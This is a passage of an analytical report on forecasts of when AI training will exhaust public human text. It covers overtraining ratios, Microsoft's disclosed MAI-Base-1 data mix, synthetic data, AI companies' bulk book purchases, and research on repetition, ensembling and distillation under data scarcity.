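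When forecasting the date text runs out, how much of the demand is attributed to overtraining depends on which ratio of tokens to parameters is considered optimal. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 on 21 times as much text as DeepMind used for Chinchilla. It used nearly 11 times the compute, which would raise the amount of text 3.3-fold at a constant ratio. If the best ratio is 100 to 200 tokens per parameter instead of 20, the amount of text rises by a further factor of 2.2 to 3.2. Overtraining accounts for the remaining factor of 2.1 to 2.9.

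With the same compute and no overtraining by its own standard, Microsoft would have trained a model with 72 to 102 billion active parameters on 10 to 14 trillion tokens. If the number of training tokens grows 2.4-fold a year, going from there to 30 trillion takes 0.8 to 1.2 years, compared with 2.1 years when starting from the Chinchilla ratio. The extra year or so comes from the switch to mixture-of-experts models, as Nesov argued, and a developer that gave up overtraining but kept this design wouldn't get that year back.

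### Which forecast came true

In the 100-fold overtraining scenario of Villalobos and colleagues, a training run would use the whole effective stock of text in 2025. The largest disclosed runs have used only about a tenth of the estimated 300 trillion tokens: about 40 trillion (Llama 4 Scout) and 36 trillion (Qwen3) in 2025, and about 33 trillion (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and 30 trillion (MAI-Base-1) in 2026. Some models were overtrained by a factor of 100, but they used relatively little compute. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning took roughly 4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Developers of large open models chose ratios closer to the fivefold scenario. In that scenario, a run would use the whole stock in 2027. This would take a dataset at least seven times as large as any disclosed so far, and the largest disclosed dataset didn't grow between 2025 and 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI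 and Google publish neither parameter nor token counts for their leading models, so this comparison leaves out the runs most likely to be the largest.

Partial disclosure doesn't help much in working out a model's ratio of tokens to parameters. Magic publishes the training compute of its own models but not their sizes or token counts. Its latest model, at 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, could have been trained on 27 trillion tokens with 10 billion active parameters, or on 2.7 trillion with 100 billion. The model summary of *Kimi K3*, the successor to Kimi K2, lists 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion but no token count. Training it at Kimi K2's ratio would have taken about 50 trillion tokens, more than any developer has disclosed, while the rough best ratio would have required only 11 trillion.

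The missing figures matter because the disclosed runs are small compared with those of the leading companies. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by Magic's calculation, or 2% of the estimate for Grok 4. Pretraining with all of Grok 4's estimated compute at Microsoft's usual 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter would take 200 to 290 trillion tokens, most of the effective stock of public text.

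## Which kinds of text the longer runs used up

A run's total token count doesn't show which kinds of text the developer used up, and few developers publish a breakdown. Microsoft AI published one in its June 2026 report on MAI-Thinking-1, the reasoning model it built from MAI-Base-1. For each kind of text, the company lists how many unique tokens it had after removing duplicates and how many tokens the model processed in training.

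### Inside Microsoft's 30 trillion tokens

The last column of this table is calculated from Microsoft's figures. It shows how long a run would have to be for each source to average eight passes if the mix stayed the same.

| Source | Unique tokens available | Training tokens | Average passes | Run length for eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 trillion | 16.4 trillion | 2.22 | 108 trillion |
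| Science and engineering | 2.2 trillion | 4.7 trillion | 2.17 | 111 trillion |
| Mathematics | 0.3 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 5.28 | 45 trillion |
| Books and journals | 0.6 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 1.65 | 145 trillion |
| Other PDFs | 2.7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.53 | 450 trillion |
| General web text | 8.1 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 0.55 | 440 trillion |
| Other multilingual text | 8.1 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 0.06 | 4,000 trillion |
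| Total | 29.2 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.03 | – |

The model read at most about 17 trillion different tokens, although it trained on about as many tokens as were available. That upper limit counts all the code, science, mathematics and books (10.5 trillion tokens) plus the 6.4 trillion tokens the model processed from the other three sources. At least 13 trillion of the training tokens were therefore repeats, and at least 12 trillion of the available tokens went unread. Microsoft's 865 training tokens per active parameter include fewer than 490 unique ones.

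Microsoft let no dataset repeat more than eight times, to avoid overfitting and because each extra pass teaches the model less. On average, mathematics stayed below this limit, which would have allowed 2.4 trillion tokens. The table gives only averages for groups of datasets, so some individual mathematics datasets may have reached eight passes.

Microsoft chose the mix by training many small models and comparing their scores on text kept out of training. If this search came close to the best mix, a sixth reading of a mathematics text helped about as much as a first reading of a web page Microsoft left out, because moving a little training from one source to another would have gained almost nothing. Mathematics was in binding shortage in the sense used earlier, since Microsoft would presumably have repeated less if it had had more. The shortage probably did little harm, because a few repeats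 are nearly as good as fresh text.

A longer run makes this kind of shortage worse. Microsoft AI describes an earlier experiment with two models, each with 23 billion active parameters and trained on about 20 trillion tokens. One model's training mix was about half code, and the other's leaned towards science. On a test of science text, the science-heavy model led at first, as expected from smaller experiments, but the code-heavy one overtook it midway through the run. Microsoft suspects the cause was two high-quality science sources that contained many near-duplicates and little variety. They made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mix and 0.3% of the other. They would have been a good choice for a short run, but the model seems to have learned most of what it could from them well before the end of a long one.

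Microsoft took the 3.55 trillion tokens for MAI-Base-1's later training stage from the same corpus. About 1.2 trillion of them (35%) were science and mathematics, drawn from material that the model had already trained on two and a half times on average. To decide how much more of each source it could use, Microsoft compared two saved copies of the model. If much of the improvement on a source came from tokens that the model now predicted with about 99% confidence or more, the model was probably memorising that source, and Microsoft set a stricter limit on further passes.

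With the same mix, a run 50% longer, at 45 trillion tokens, would make eight passes over the mathematics text on average. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, they would grow that much in about six months. Code and science would reach eight passes about a year later. At Microsoft's usual ratios, Grok 4's compute would allow a run of 200 to 290 trillion tokens. Changing the mix would hardly help a run of that length, because eight passes over the entire corpus, including all the multilingual text, would provide only 234 trillion tokens.

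### Why so much web text went unread

Microsoft left at least 45% of its general web text unused, even after filtering out most of the pages it had crawled. It started with about 1.2 trillion pages. Filters for adult content, piracy and other unwanted material cut this to 794 billion, and removing exact copies cut it to 423 billion. Removing near-copies left 73 billion pages in English and 117 billion in other languages. Microsoft then used a quality model to remove the lowest-rated 70% of the English pages, and further checks, such as for punctuation and repeated phrases, left 4.6 billion. It added 2.8 billion pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

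A developer short of ordinary web text would have loosened these filters before leaving so many good pages unused, which is strong evidence that the quantity of web text did not limit the run. This evidence also supports the argument from Llama 3, and it has the advantage that Microsoft's figures separate web pages from the text the company valued more.

The same figures suggest that the stock of usable text may be smaller than forecast. Microsoft's main filters kept about 6% of the deduplicated English pages from its own crawl, although separate filters recovered some pages on science and code. The forecast assumed 10 to 40%, or about 100 trillion tokens in the middle case before adjusting for repetition. Microsoft's whole corpus, excluding code, has about 22 trillion. If that were all the good text in existence, it would be used up about 1.7 years sooner at 2.4-fold annual growth. That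 figure is surely too low for the world as a whole, because Microsoft leaves out sites that ask crawlers to stay away, tries to remove pages written by AI, and rejects text that other developers would accept. But a single developer can't necessarily use all the text that the forecast counts.

The mix also reflects what Microsoft wanted the model to do. In the score that guided its choice, coding had a weight of 50%, science and mathematics 17.5% each, general knowledge 10% and other languages 5%. The low weight on other languages largely explains why 94% of the "other multilingual" text went unused. Microsoft counted a science text in French under science, so this row holds only what was left over. A company building a model for Indonesian or Arabic speakers would have chosen a different mix, and might have run short of text in those languages.

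General web text would have lasted under most other goals too. Training on all 8.1 trillion tokens once would have taken 27% of the run, and even a developer that gave web text half of its training would have averaged fewer than two passes. There was little spare mathematics text. It made up 5.4% of the mix, far below the weight of mathematics in the score, and matching that weight would have taken about 17 passes, well over the limit of eight. The share doesn't need to match the weight, though, because code and science text may also teach a model mathematics.

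Very little of the web is mathematics. Microsoft extracted 680 billion tokens of English science text from both crawls, but only 76 billion of them concerned mathematics. It found another 58 billion tokens of good mathematics in other languages. Most of the rest of its 300 billion tokens probably came from PDFs, which it had to convert to text with character-recognition software.

It is harder to say whether code is scarce, because the amount depends on how a developer prepares it. Microsoft got 1.26 trillion tokens from the latest versions of files on GitHub, the largest public host of code. It got another 4.5 trillion from commits, which are records of changes to a program, and 1.19 trillion from pull requests, which are proposed changes and the discussion of them. In these last two datasets, the model learns to predict a change from the file as it was before. The token counts probably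 include the older versions of files, so the 7.4 trillion "unique" tokens would contain much code that appears more than once. Microsoft got this extra training material from repositories it already had, which isn't possible to the same extent with a novel or a news article.

### Machine-written text in the totals

Microsoft used no text written by language models in this pretraining run, so the amount of repetition shows how far its human text fell short of the tokens it needed. Many other developers make up part of such a shortfall with machine-written (synthetic) text, so their token counts overstate how much human text they used.

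| Model | Training tokens | Machine-written text disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (Microsoft, 2024) | about 10 trillion | 40% synthetic, plus 15% rewritten web pages |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) | 36 trillion | "trillions" of tokens, share not given |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) | 15.5 trillion | rephrased knowledge and mathematics texts, amount not given |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (NVIDIA, 2025) | 25 trillion | at least 2.1 trillion tokens of rephrased web pages |
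| Trinity Large (Arcee AI, 2026) | 17 trillion | over 8 trillion tokens generated, share of the run not given |
| MAI-Base-1 (Microsoft, 2026) | 30 trillion | none |

The largest amount of synthetic text reported with a breakdown by type is for Trinity Large, an open-weight model with 13 billion active parameters. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), the data company DatologyAI generated about 6.5 trillion tokens of web text, 1 trillion in other languages and 0.8 trillion of code. DatologyAI started with good human-written documents and had a model rewrite them, for example as questions and answers or in the tone of a teacher.

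DatologyAI produced 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text and prepared a mix of 20 trillion tokens, and Arcee trained on a proportional sample of 17 trillion. Sirovatka and colleagues don't say whether all the synthetic text went into the mix. If it did, it made up about 40% of the mix (8 of 20 trillion), and Arcee trained on roughly 7 trillion synthetic tokens and 10 trillion others.

For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA used five prompts to have one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models rewrite web pages of medium-high quality, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. That is 8% of the training total if the model trained on each of them once, but this figure is a minimum because it leaves out synthetic text in NVIDIA's older datasets. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write textbooks, questions and answers, and code for Qwen3's training data. Neither company has disclosed enough to work out how much human-written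 text its model trained on.

Rephrasing is more like repeating text than finding new text. The facts come from the original page, but the wording differs, so deduplication software will usually count the new version as unique. A count of unique tokens can therefore overstate how much human writing a corpus contains. A run with 40% synthetic text needs 40% less human text than a run of the same size with none. If datasets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, that reduction delays the date when public human text runs out by about seven months.

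Synthetic text is weak evidence that a developer was short of text unless the developer also says why it used it. Most of DatologyAI's synthetic text came from web pages, which Microsoft had in surplus, but the rewriting started from the best pages, a small part of the web. Training on a clearer version of a page may also improve a model more per token, which saves compute even when text is plentiful. Moonshot did give limited supplies of high-quality text as a reason to get more out of each token, which points to a shortage of good text there, and it rephrased texts partly to avoid the overfitting that comes from plain repetition.

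### "Peak data"

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, made the best-known claim of a general shortage. In a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024, he said the field had reached "peak data" because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet.

If he meant that training sets had stopped growing, he was wrong. The largest disclosed text dataset at the time was Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens, about 6% of the effective stock, and within five months Qwen3 had doubled that token count. As a claim about supply, his remark agrees with the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues, in which demand grows much faster than the stock. He had inside knowledge of a leading laboratory, but he was predicting a general shortage and gave no figures to show that one had already arrived.

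### The market for old books

Purchases are better evidence than speeches, because they show what companies will pay for. In early 2024 Anthropic stepped up a secret programme called Project Panama, in which contractors cut the spines off printed books and scanned the pages. An internal document from a copyright case described the aim as "to destructively scan all the books in the world" (Washington Post, quoted in Price 2026, *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions*). *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese column published by TMTPost in July 2026, puts the spending at tens of millions of dollars in a year for millions of books.

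By 2026 booksellers in several countries were receiving very large orders. The Irish Times' *A ‘bananas’ order for 5,000 obscure titles from a bookshop in Galway* (2026) also describes orders of €10,000 to €50,000 in Berlin. Most buyers don't identify themselves, and booksellers only suspect that AI companies are behind the orders. But in *Why tech companies are buying up tons of rare old books* (Ryan, Summers and Yu, 2026), a reporter for the news site 404 Media says it traced one shipment to an Amazon warehouse used for AI training. The Korea Daily's *Anthropic Used Books* (2026) reports that Anthropic acquired large shipments of books from across Europe through scanning firms. Anthropic told BBC News that buying books is common in the industry and that it doesn't buy and destroy rare ones, according to Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected*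 (2026).

Books can't do much to relieve a general shortage of text because there are too few of them. A book of 80,000 words has about 100,000 tokens. Two million books, the upper end of one supplier's proposal to Anthropic, would hold about 200 billion tokens, less than 1% of Microsoft's run. ISBNdb, a book-data company that now arranges bulk purchases for AI developers, lists 111 million titles. If each had 80,000 words and a buyer could find them all, they would come to about 11 trillion tokens, or 4% of the effective stock.

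However, 200 billion tokens is a lot of book text. It would add a third to the 600 billion tokens of books and journals in Microsoft's corpus. The company acquired those books and journals partly through direct agreements with publishers, and trained on them more than once.

The prices also suggest that buyers value books highly. TMTPost reports that an executive at the publisher Packt described offers of about $10 a book for a permanent training licence as unattractive. At 100,000 tokens a book, that is about $100 per million tokens. Training a model the size of MAI-Base-1 on a million tokens costs roughly 30 cents, assuming a chip that rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. This comparison exaggerates the difference because a developer can reuse a licensed book in many models, but even over ten models and several passes in each, the text would cost more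 than the compute. Developers would be unlikely to pay that much for pages like those Microsoft did not train on.

Some of the demand is for lawful copies rather than new text. In 2025 a US judge, William Alsup, ruled that training on purchased books did not breach copyright. He treated pirated copies differently, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over those it had downloaded. A company that buys a book after such a case may be replacing a file it already had. That purchase would suggest a shortage of text the company can safely use, which matters to developers but isn't what the forecasts measure.

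Buyers may also want old books because no chatbot could have written them. ISBNdb advertises books printed before 2022 for this reason, and TMTPost describes bulk orders with no preference for any subject or author, which fits that motive. The column cites a Stanford estimate that AI has written more than half of new web content since early 2025. If that is right, the supply of human text is growing more slowly than the web. AI writing doesn't reduce the amount of older text, though, and developers can still use web pages archived before 2022.

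At least one buyer was more selective. In the summer of 2026, a Dutch antiquarian bookseller received a request for 3,001 titles, mostly from 2020 and 2021, from academic publishers such as Elsevier, Wiley and Oxford University Press. SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026), a blog post that draws on reporting by Fortune, names the sender as 2077AI, which describes itself as a non-profit in Singapore that builds open datasets. Recent scholarly books are close to the science and mathematics text that Microsoft repeated most.

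### Chinese-language text

Reports of a shortage in China concern Chinese-language text. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cites figures from the tracking firm W3Techs that put Chinese at 1.3% of web content and English at nearly half. The same share of the forecast's 510 trillion tokens of web text is about 7 trillion tokens, of which 10 to 40%, or 0.7 to 2.7 trillion, would be good enough to train on. This estimate is very rough, because W3Techs counts websites and a Chinese site may hold more or less text than an English one.

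On these figures, no developer could fill a modern training run with good Chinese web pages. TMTPost makes this point about DeepSeek-V3, whose 14.8 trillion training tokens exceed any plausible supply of good Chinese text. But DeepSeek didn't need that much Chinese, since a model can learn most of its mathematics, programming and science from English. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on text in 119 languages, and several of the longest disclosed runs are by Chinese developers. Chinese developers may still lack text about Chinese law, history and daily life, which English sources cover poorly.

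Part of that text exists but is unavailable to outside developers. Stan reports that the companies behind WeChat, China's main messaging service, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, don't share their data with them. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build checked training datasets by 2028, in fields that include manufacturing, energy, health care and self-driving cars. Much of that data would be specialised records, which more web pages in any language could not replace.

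## Whether developers would stop overtraining if text grew scarce

A developer that can't get more good text can still use more compute. It can train a larger model on the text it has, go through that text more times, or have a small model learn from a larger one. If these options are cheap, it matters less when a training run will use the whole stock of text.

Overtraining also gives developers some slack. The ratio of tokens to parameters is r = 6D²/C, so if a developer's text stops growing while its compute grows fivefold a year, the ratio falls fivefold a year. A developer at 100 tokens per parameter would fall to the compute-optimal 20 after one year. With the same growth in compute, fivefold overtraining also brings full use of the stock one year closer. Both periods equal ln(k)/ln(g) for an overtraining factor k and annual compute growth g. Overtraining therefore brings forward the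 date of full use, but not the date when a lack of text pushes developers below the compute-optimal ratio. During the year of slack, however, the model grows fivefold, and so does the compute needed for each token it serves.

### Larger models on the same text

In an appendix to the 2024 paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much developers could gain by undertraining, which means using fewer tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. They fixed the text at 300 trillion tokens and put all additional compute into more parameters. They estimated that the gain could be as large as that from 100 times as much compute with unlimited text. Achieving that gain would take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, enough for three to six years of ever slower progress.

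Under the corrected loss formula, the compute-optimal model for 300 trillion tokens has about 22 trillion parameters and takes 3.9 × 10^28 FLOP to train. The table starts from that model.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Avoidable loss | Compute for the same loss with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 22 trillion | 14 | 0.0217 | 1 times |
| 10 times | 220 trillion | 1.4 | 0.0155 | 6 times |
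| 100 times | 2,200 trillion | 0.14 | 0.0128 | 19 times |
| 1,000 times | 22,000 trillion | 0.014 | 0.0116 | 34 times |
| No limit | No limit | 0 | 0.0106 | 56 times |

Progress levels off because a larger model reduces only the size penalty, which is about half of the avoidable loss at the start. The text penalty stays at 0.0106 however many parameters the developer adds. The ceiling is 56 times, so "two orders of magnitude" is a generous rounding.

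The first tenfold increase in model size is a fairly good tradeoff, and it brings the ratio close to GPT-3's 1.7 tokens per parameter. But the larger model needs ten times as much compute for every token it serves. Developers overtrain to make models cheap to run, and undertraining gives up that benefit. Undertraining suits a company that wants the best possible model for a few demanding uses, or one that plans to train smaller models from it.

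Even these figures are probably optimistic. Videau and colleagues' results suggest that, with a fixed amount of text, extra parameters help less than the formula predicts. The 300 trillion tokens also include an allowance for repeated passes, and repetition harms large models more than small ones.

### Going through the text again

A developer can keep its model small by repeating its training text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) studied repetition in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens. In some experiments they fixed the amount of unique text and varied the model size and the number of passes through it. In others they fixed the compute and replaced fresh text with repeats.

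A few passes did almost no harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times had a loss only 0.5% higher than one that went through 178 billion tokens once. Muennighoff and colleagues summarised their results by converting U unique tokens and p passes into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

fresh equivalent = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(p−1)/15))]

Training on the same text four times is worth as much as training once on 3.7 times as much unique text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much.

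"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" recommended increasing the number of passes over the data slightly faster than the number of parameters, and tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP. The resulting model had 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla formula would give and still reached a lower loss. This helps developers who want cheap inference, because smaller models cost less to run.

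*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* makes the opposite recommendation, because its formula includes the harm from overfitting. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, its formula gives a model with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, while the earlier formula gives 950 million parameters and seven passes. The larger model had lower prediction error, with a perplexity of 17.7 compared with 19.3 for the smaller one. But it would take more than twice as much compute to serve, so a developer with many users might still prefer the smaller model.

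Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, help explain why studies disagree about model size. On a fixed body of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed. The harm from repetition depended on the number of extra passes divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter.

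They also measured the number of passes at which the average repeated token is worth half a fresh one:

critical passes ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

This gives about 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter, which makes the text worth 3.3 times its size in fresh text. That is close to the allowance for repetition in the middle case of the 2024 forecast. At 300 tokens per parameter, 15 times the Chinchilla ratio, it gives about 10.6 passes, and the text is worth 5.8 times its size. Overtrained models may therefore get more out of the same stock, which would offset part of their greater demand. At 300 tokens per parameter, demand is 3.9 times as high, but the useful stock is 1.8 times as large. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, the stock is then fully used about 0.9 years sooner than at the Chinchilla ratio, instead of 1.5 years sooner.

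This is a long extrapolation, since the formula is based on models with 23 to 361 million parameters. Repeating text is probably still a better first resort than adding artificial data. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, models that repeated 100 million tokens of ordinary text predicted new text better than models that used part of the same compute to train on artificial data, such as strings of nested brackets.

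### Training methods for scarce text

Most of these experiments used settings that suit a single pass. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens if compute were unlimited. With standard settings, adding passes or parameters eventually made the results worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when each was trained for its best number of passes.

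The first improvement was stronger weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero and makes it harder for the model to memorise the text. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, loss fell steadily as the models grew. Kim and colleagues estimated that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best standard model.

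They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns, so three models with 300 million parameters each together did better than the estimate for a single model of infinite size. The estimated loss for infinitely many infinitely large models was 3.17, and the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. The best ensemble they actually trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and the standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much text to match that.

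An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues used distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". They had eight models with 300 million parameters each generate text together, then trained a new model of the same size on this text and the original 200 million tokens. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement with an eighth of the parameters. If this worked for commercial models, a developer could use extra training compute in place of more text and still have a model that takes little compute to run.

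The researchers also tried their methods on mathematics, one of the scarcer kinds of text. An ensemble of eight existing 3-billion-parameter models, each trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematics, averaged 40.6% on three tests. A single model trained on 73 billion tokens with the usual settings scored 39.2%. Part of this saving in text came from changing how much text the model processed between updates, rather than from repetition or ensembling. That change had already raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

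These experiments are far smaller than commercial training runs. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 on 150,000 times as many tokens as the main experiments used. Kim and colleagues found similar savings when they checked their methods on up to 1.6 billion tokens, but that is about a 19,000th of what Microsoft used.

### Larger tests and new obstacles

In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) later tested repetition on somewhat more text, training models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 3 billion unique tokens. The main change was a smaller batch, which is the amount of text a model processes between adjustments to its parameters. Small batches make each adjustment noisier, which seems to discourage memorising. Cutting the documents into new sequences at each pass also helped.

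With all the changes, the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept improving for 32 passes over a billion tokens, and the 153-million-parameter model kept improving for 240 passes. By then, the smaller model had trained on about 1,600 tokens per parameter, of which fewer than 7 were unique. So at least a very small model can be extremely overtrained on very little text.

The obstacle is time, because each adjustment has to wait for the one before, and small batches leave less work for additional chips to share. Min extrapolated the results to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens, and estimated that training would take 214 passes and 22.6 years on about 6,100 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The compute would be about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, less than twice the estimate for Grok 4. Eight times as many chips would cut the time only to about six years. Min presents this as an illustration,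 since it lies so far beyond the experiments. A developer could stop much earlier or use larger batches and accept a smaller gain.

Mixture-of-experts models are another obstacle, because most of the largest open models now use this design. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared them with dense models that had the same number of active parameters, from 80 million to 1 billion. Dense models with 80 million parameters could be trained on text repeated eight times with little harm, but the mixture-of-experts models began to get worse at four repetitions and did worse than the dense ones at 32. Total parameters determined the harm, since those left idle to save compute still give a model more room to memorise.

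Jha and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training, partly offsets the harm from repeating text. With strong forms of dropout, mixture-of-experts models beat dense ones even at more than 64 repetitions, though no method matched fresh text. Raising the ratio from 20 to 80 tokens per active parameter did not visibly change how well models tolerated repetition. Chai and Xiong's formula predicts that this tolerance would rise from 5.5 to 7.7 passes, but an experiment that doubles the repetitions at each step could easily miss that increase.

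The kind of text also matters. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) mixes repeated high-quality text with fresh web pages and finds that the best number of repetitions differs greatly between subjects. For mathematics, it rises with model size when the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. This is encouraging for developers that, like Microsoft, mainly repeat their scarcest sources. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, fresh web text seemed to protect models from overfitting to repeated academic papers, but it didn't protect them from overfitting to repeated code.

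Ensembles may be far from worthwhile at commercial scale. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, give a rule for when two models become a better use of compute than one:

C ≈ 14,000 × U^1.9

For 100 million unique tokens, ensembles become worthwhile at about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. For 10 trillion, the threshold would be about 7 × 10^28, or 140 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The rule comes from experiments with at most 400 million tokens, so the exact figure is unreliable, but large developers would probably run short of compute long before reaching the threshold. Better settings for a single model are more realistic, though their gains can be modest. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate that their new method, which hides random parts of the text during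 training, helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

### Learning from a larger model

Distillation can also work without generated text. The teacher reads the training text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the student learns to match these probabilities. Ordinary training uses only the token that came next, while the teacher's probabilities also show which other tokens would have been plausible, so the student learns more from each page.

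*Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*, Vladimir Nesov's essay, reads Google's results for Gemma 2 as showing similar performance with half as many tokens. Running the teacher takes a moderate amount of extra compute. A teacher the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 model would need about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to process the 15.6 trillion tokens that model was trained on, a third of the compute used to train it. The developer has to run the teacher over the text only once, however many times the student trains on it.

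In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tested the method more widely, with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. Distillation beat ordinary training only while the student's text or compute stayed below a threshold that rose with the student's size. It was also worthwhile only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. A better teacher didn't always help, because its predictions could become too hard for the student to imitate.

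The threshold seems to count against distillation for heavily overtrained models, but a developer short of text can't always get enough to reach it, and Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation mostly with ordinary training on fresh text. Their design may make distillation look better than it would be under a shortage, because their teachers had trained on different text from their students and could pass on information the students had never seen. A developer that had used all its text on the teacher would have no new text for the student. Some of the benefit remains even then, since Kim and colleagues used the same text for both and found that even a student of the same design and size outperformed its teacher.

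Distillation can make undertraining more attractive, because a developer could train one very large model on scarce text, keep it mainly as a teacher, and serve a smaller student. It can't do much for the largest model, which has no larger teacher.

### Whether small models run out first

Nesov argues that small models will run out of text before large ones, because a small model needs so little compute to process an enormous amount of text. For a large model, he assumes 20 passes over 100 trillion tokens of useful natural text. He also assumes a best ratio of 150 tokens per parameter, partly because repetition seemed to raise the best ratio in small experiments. These assumptions give a model with 13 trillion active parameters and a training run of 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP, which he estimated would need about $800 billion of the chips and data centres available in 2025.

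Nesov considers 60 passes reasonable for small models, since results in Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments got worse only beyond that point. A model with 9 billion parameters could then train on all 100 trillion tokens 60 times using about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He estimates that a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, which already existed in 2024, could do this in three months. The large run needs about 500 times as much compute, which would take nearly four more years to reach if compute grows fivefold a year.

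Later experiments by Min and by Chai and Xiong support the claim that small models tolerate more repetition, but the limit depends heavily on the training method, so the figure of 60 is not fixed. Many models that are cheap to run now use a mixture-of-experts design, and their total size may lower the limit. Min's work also casts doubt on the three-month estimate, which requires very large batches. Nesov acknowledged this problem and suggested a way round it.

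Developers have had the compute for such runs for about two years, but no disclosed small model comes close to one, probably because the extra compute would improve the model so little. By the loss formula, 60 passes over 100 trillion tokens would take 400 times as much compute as one pass over 15 trillion, but would lower a 9-billion-parameter model's avoidable loss by only about 13%. A 15-billion-parameter model could reach the same loss with one pass over the 15 trillion tokens. The smaller model would have to serve nearly 30 quadrillion tokens before the compute it saved at inference made up for the extra training compute.

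Small models can therefore run out of text first, but larger ones suffer proportionally more from a shortage. With 15 trillion training tokens, limited text accounts for about 16% of the avoidable loss in a model with 9 billion parameters and about 41% in one with 405 billion. Even unlimited text would remove less than half of the avoidable loss in either model.

### How far the date moves

These alternatives do more to reduce the consequences of running out of new text than to change the calculation that overtraining makes it happen sooner. A developer that returned from 100 to 20 tokens per parameter at the same compute would run out a year later, but its model would be 2.2 times as large. A company with hundreds of millions of users might prefer to keep the smaller model, use up the stock of text a year sooner, and repeat text from then on.

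Better training methods could delay the date of full use by more. If the 3.75-fold reduction in the text needed that Kim and colleagues measured held for the whole stock, the delay would be about 1.5 years at 2.4-fold annual growth, which would more than offset fivefold overtraining. There is no good evidence yet that it would hold, and part of the reduction depends on ensembles. Halving the text that a student model needs would correspond to a delay of about 0.8 years, but it would help only smaller models, and the date depends on the largest training run.

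Even if overtraining shows that text was plentiful, present ratios can guide forecasts only so far ahead. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 at 4 to 9 times its own estimate of the best ratio. If its text stayed at 30 trillion tokens while its compute grew fivefold a year, it would reach that best ratio in about 11 to 16 months. Meta's largest Llama 3 model was already near its estimated optimum, so it had no such slack. Epoch AI measured a 3.1-fold annual rise in tokens per active parameter, but a forecast that extended this trend would miss a reversal that could come quickly.
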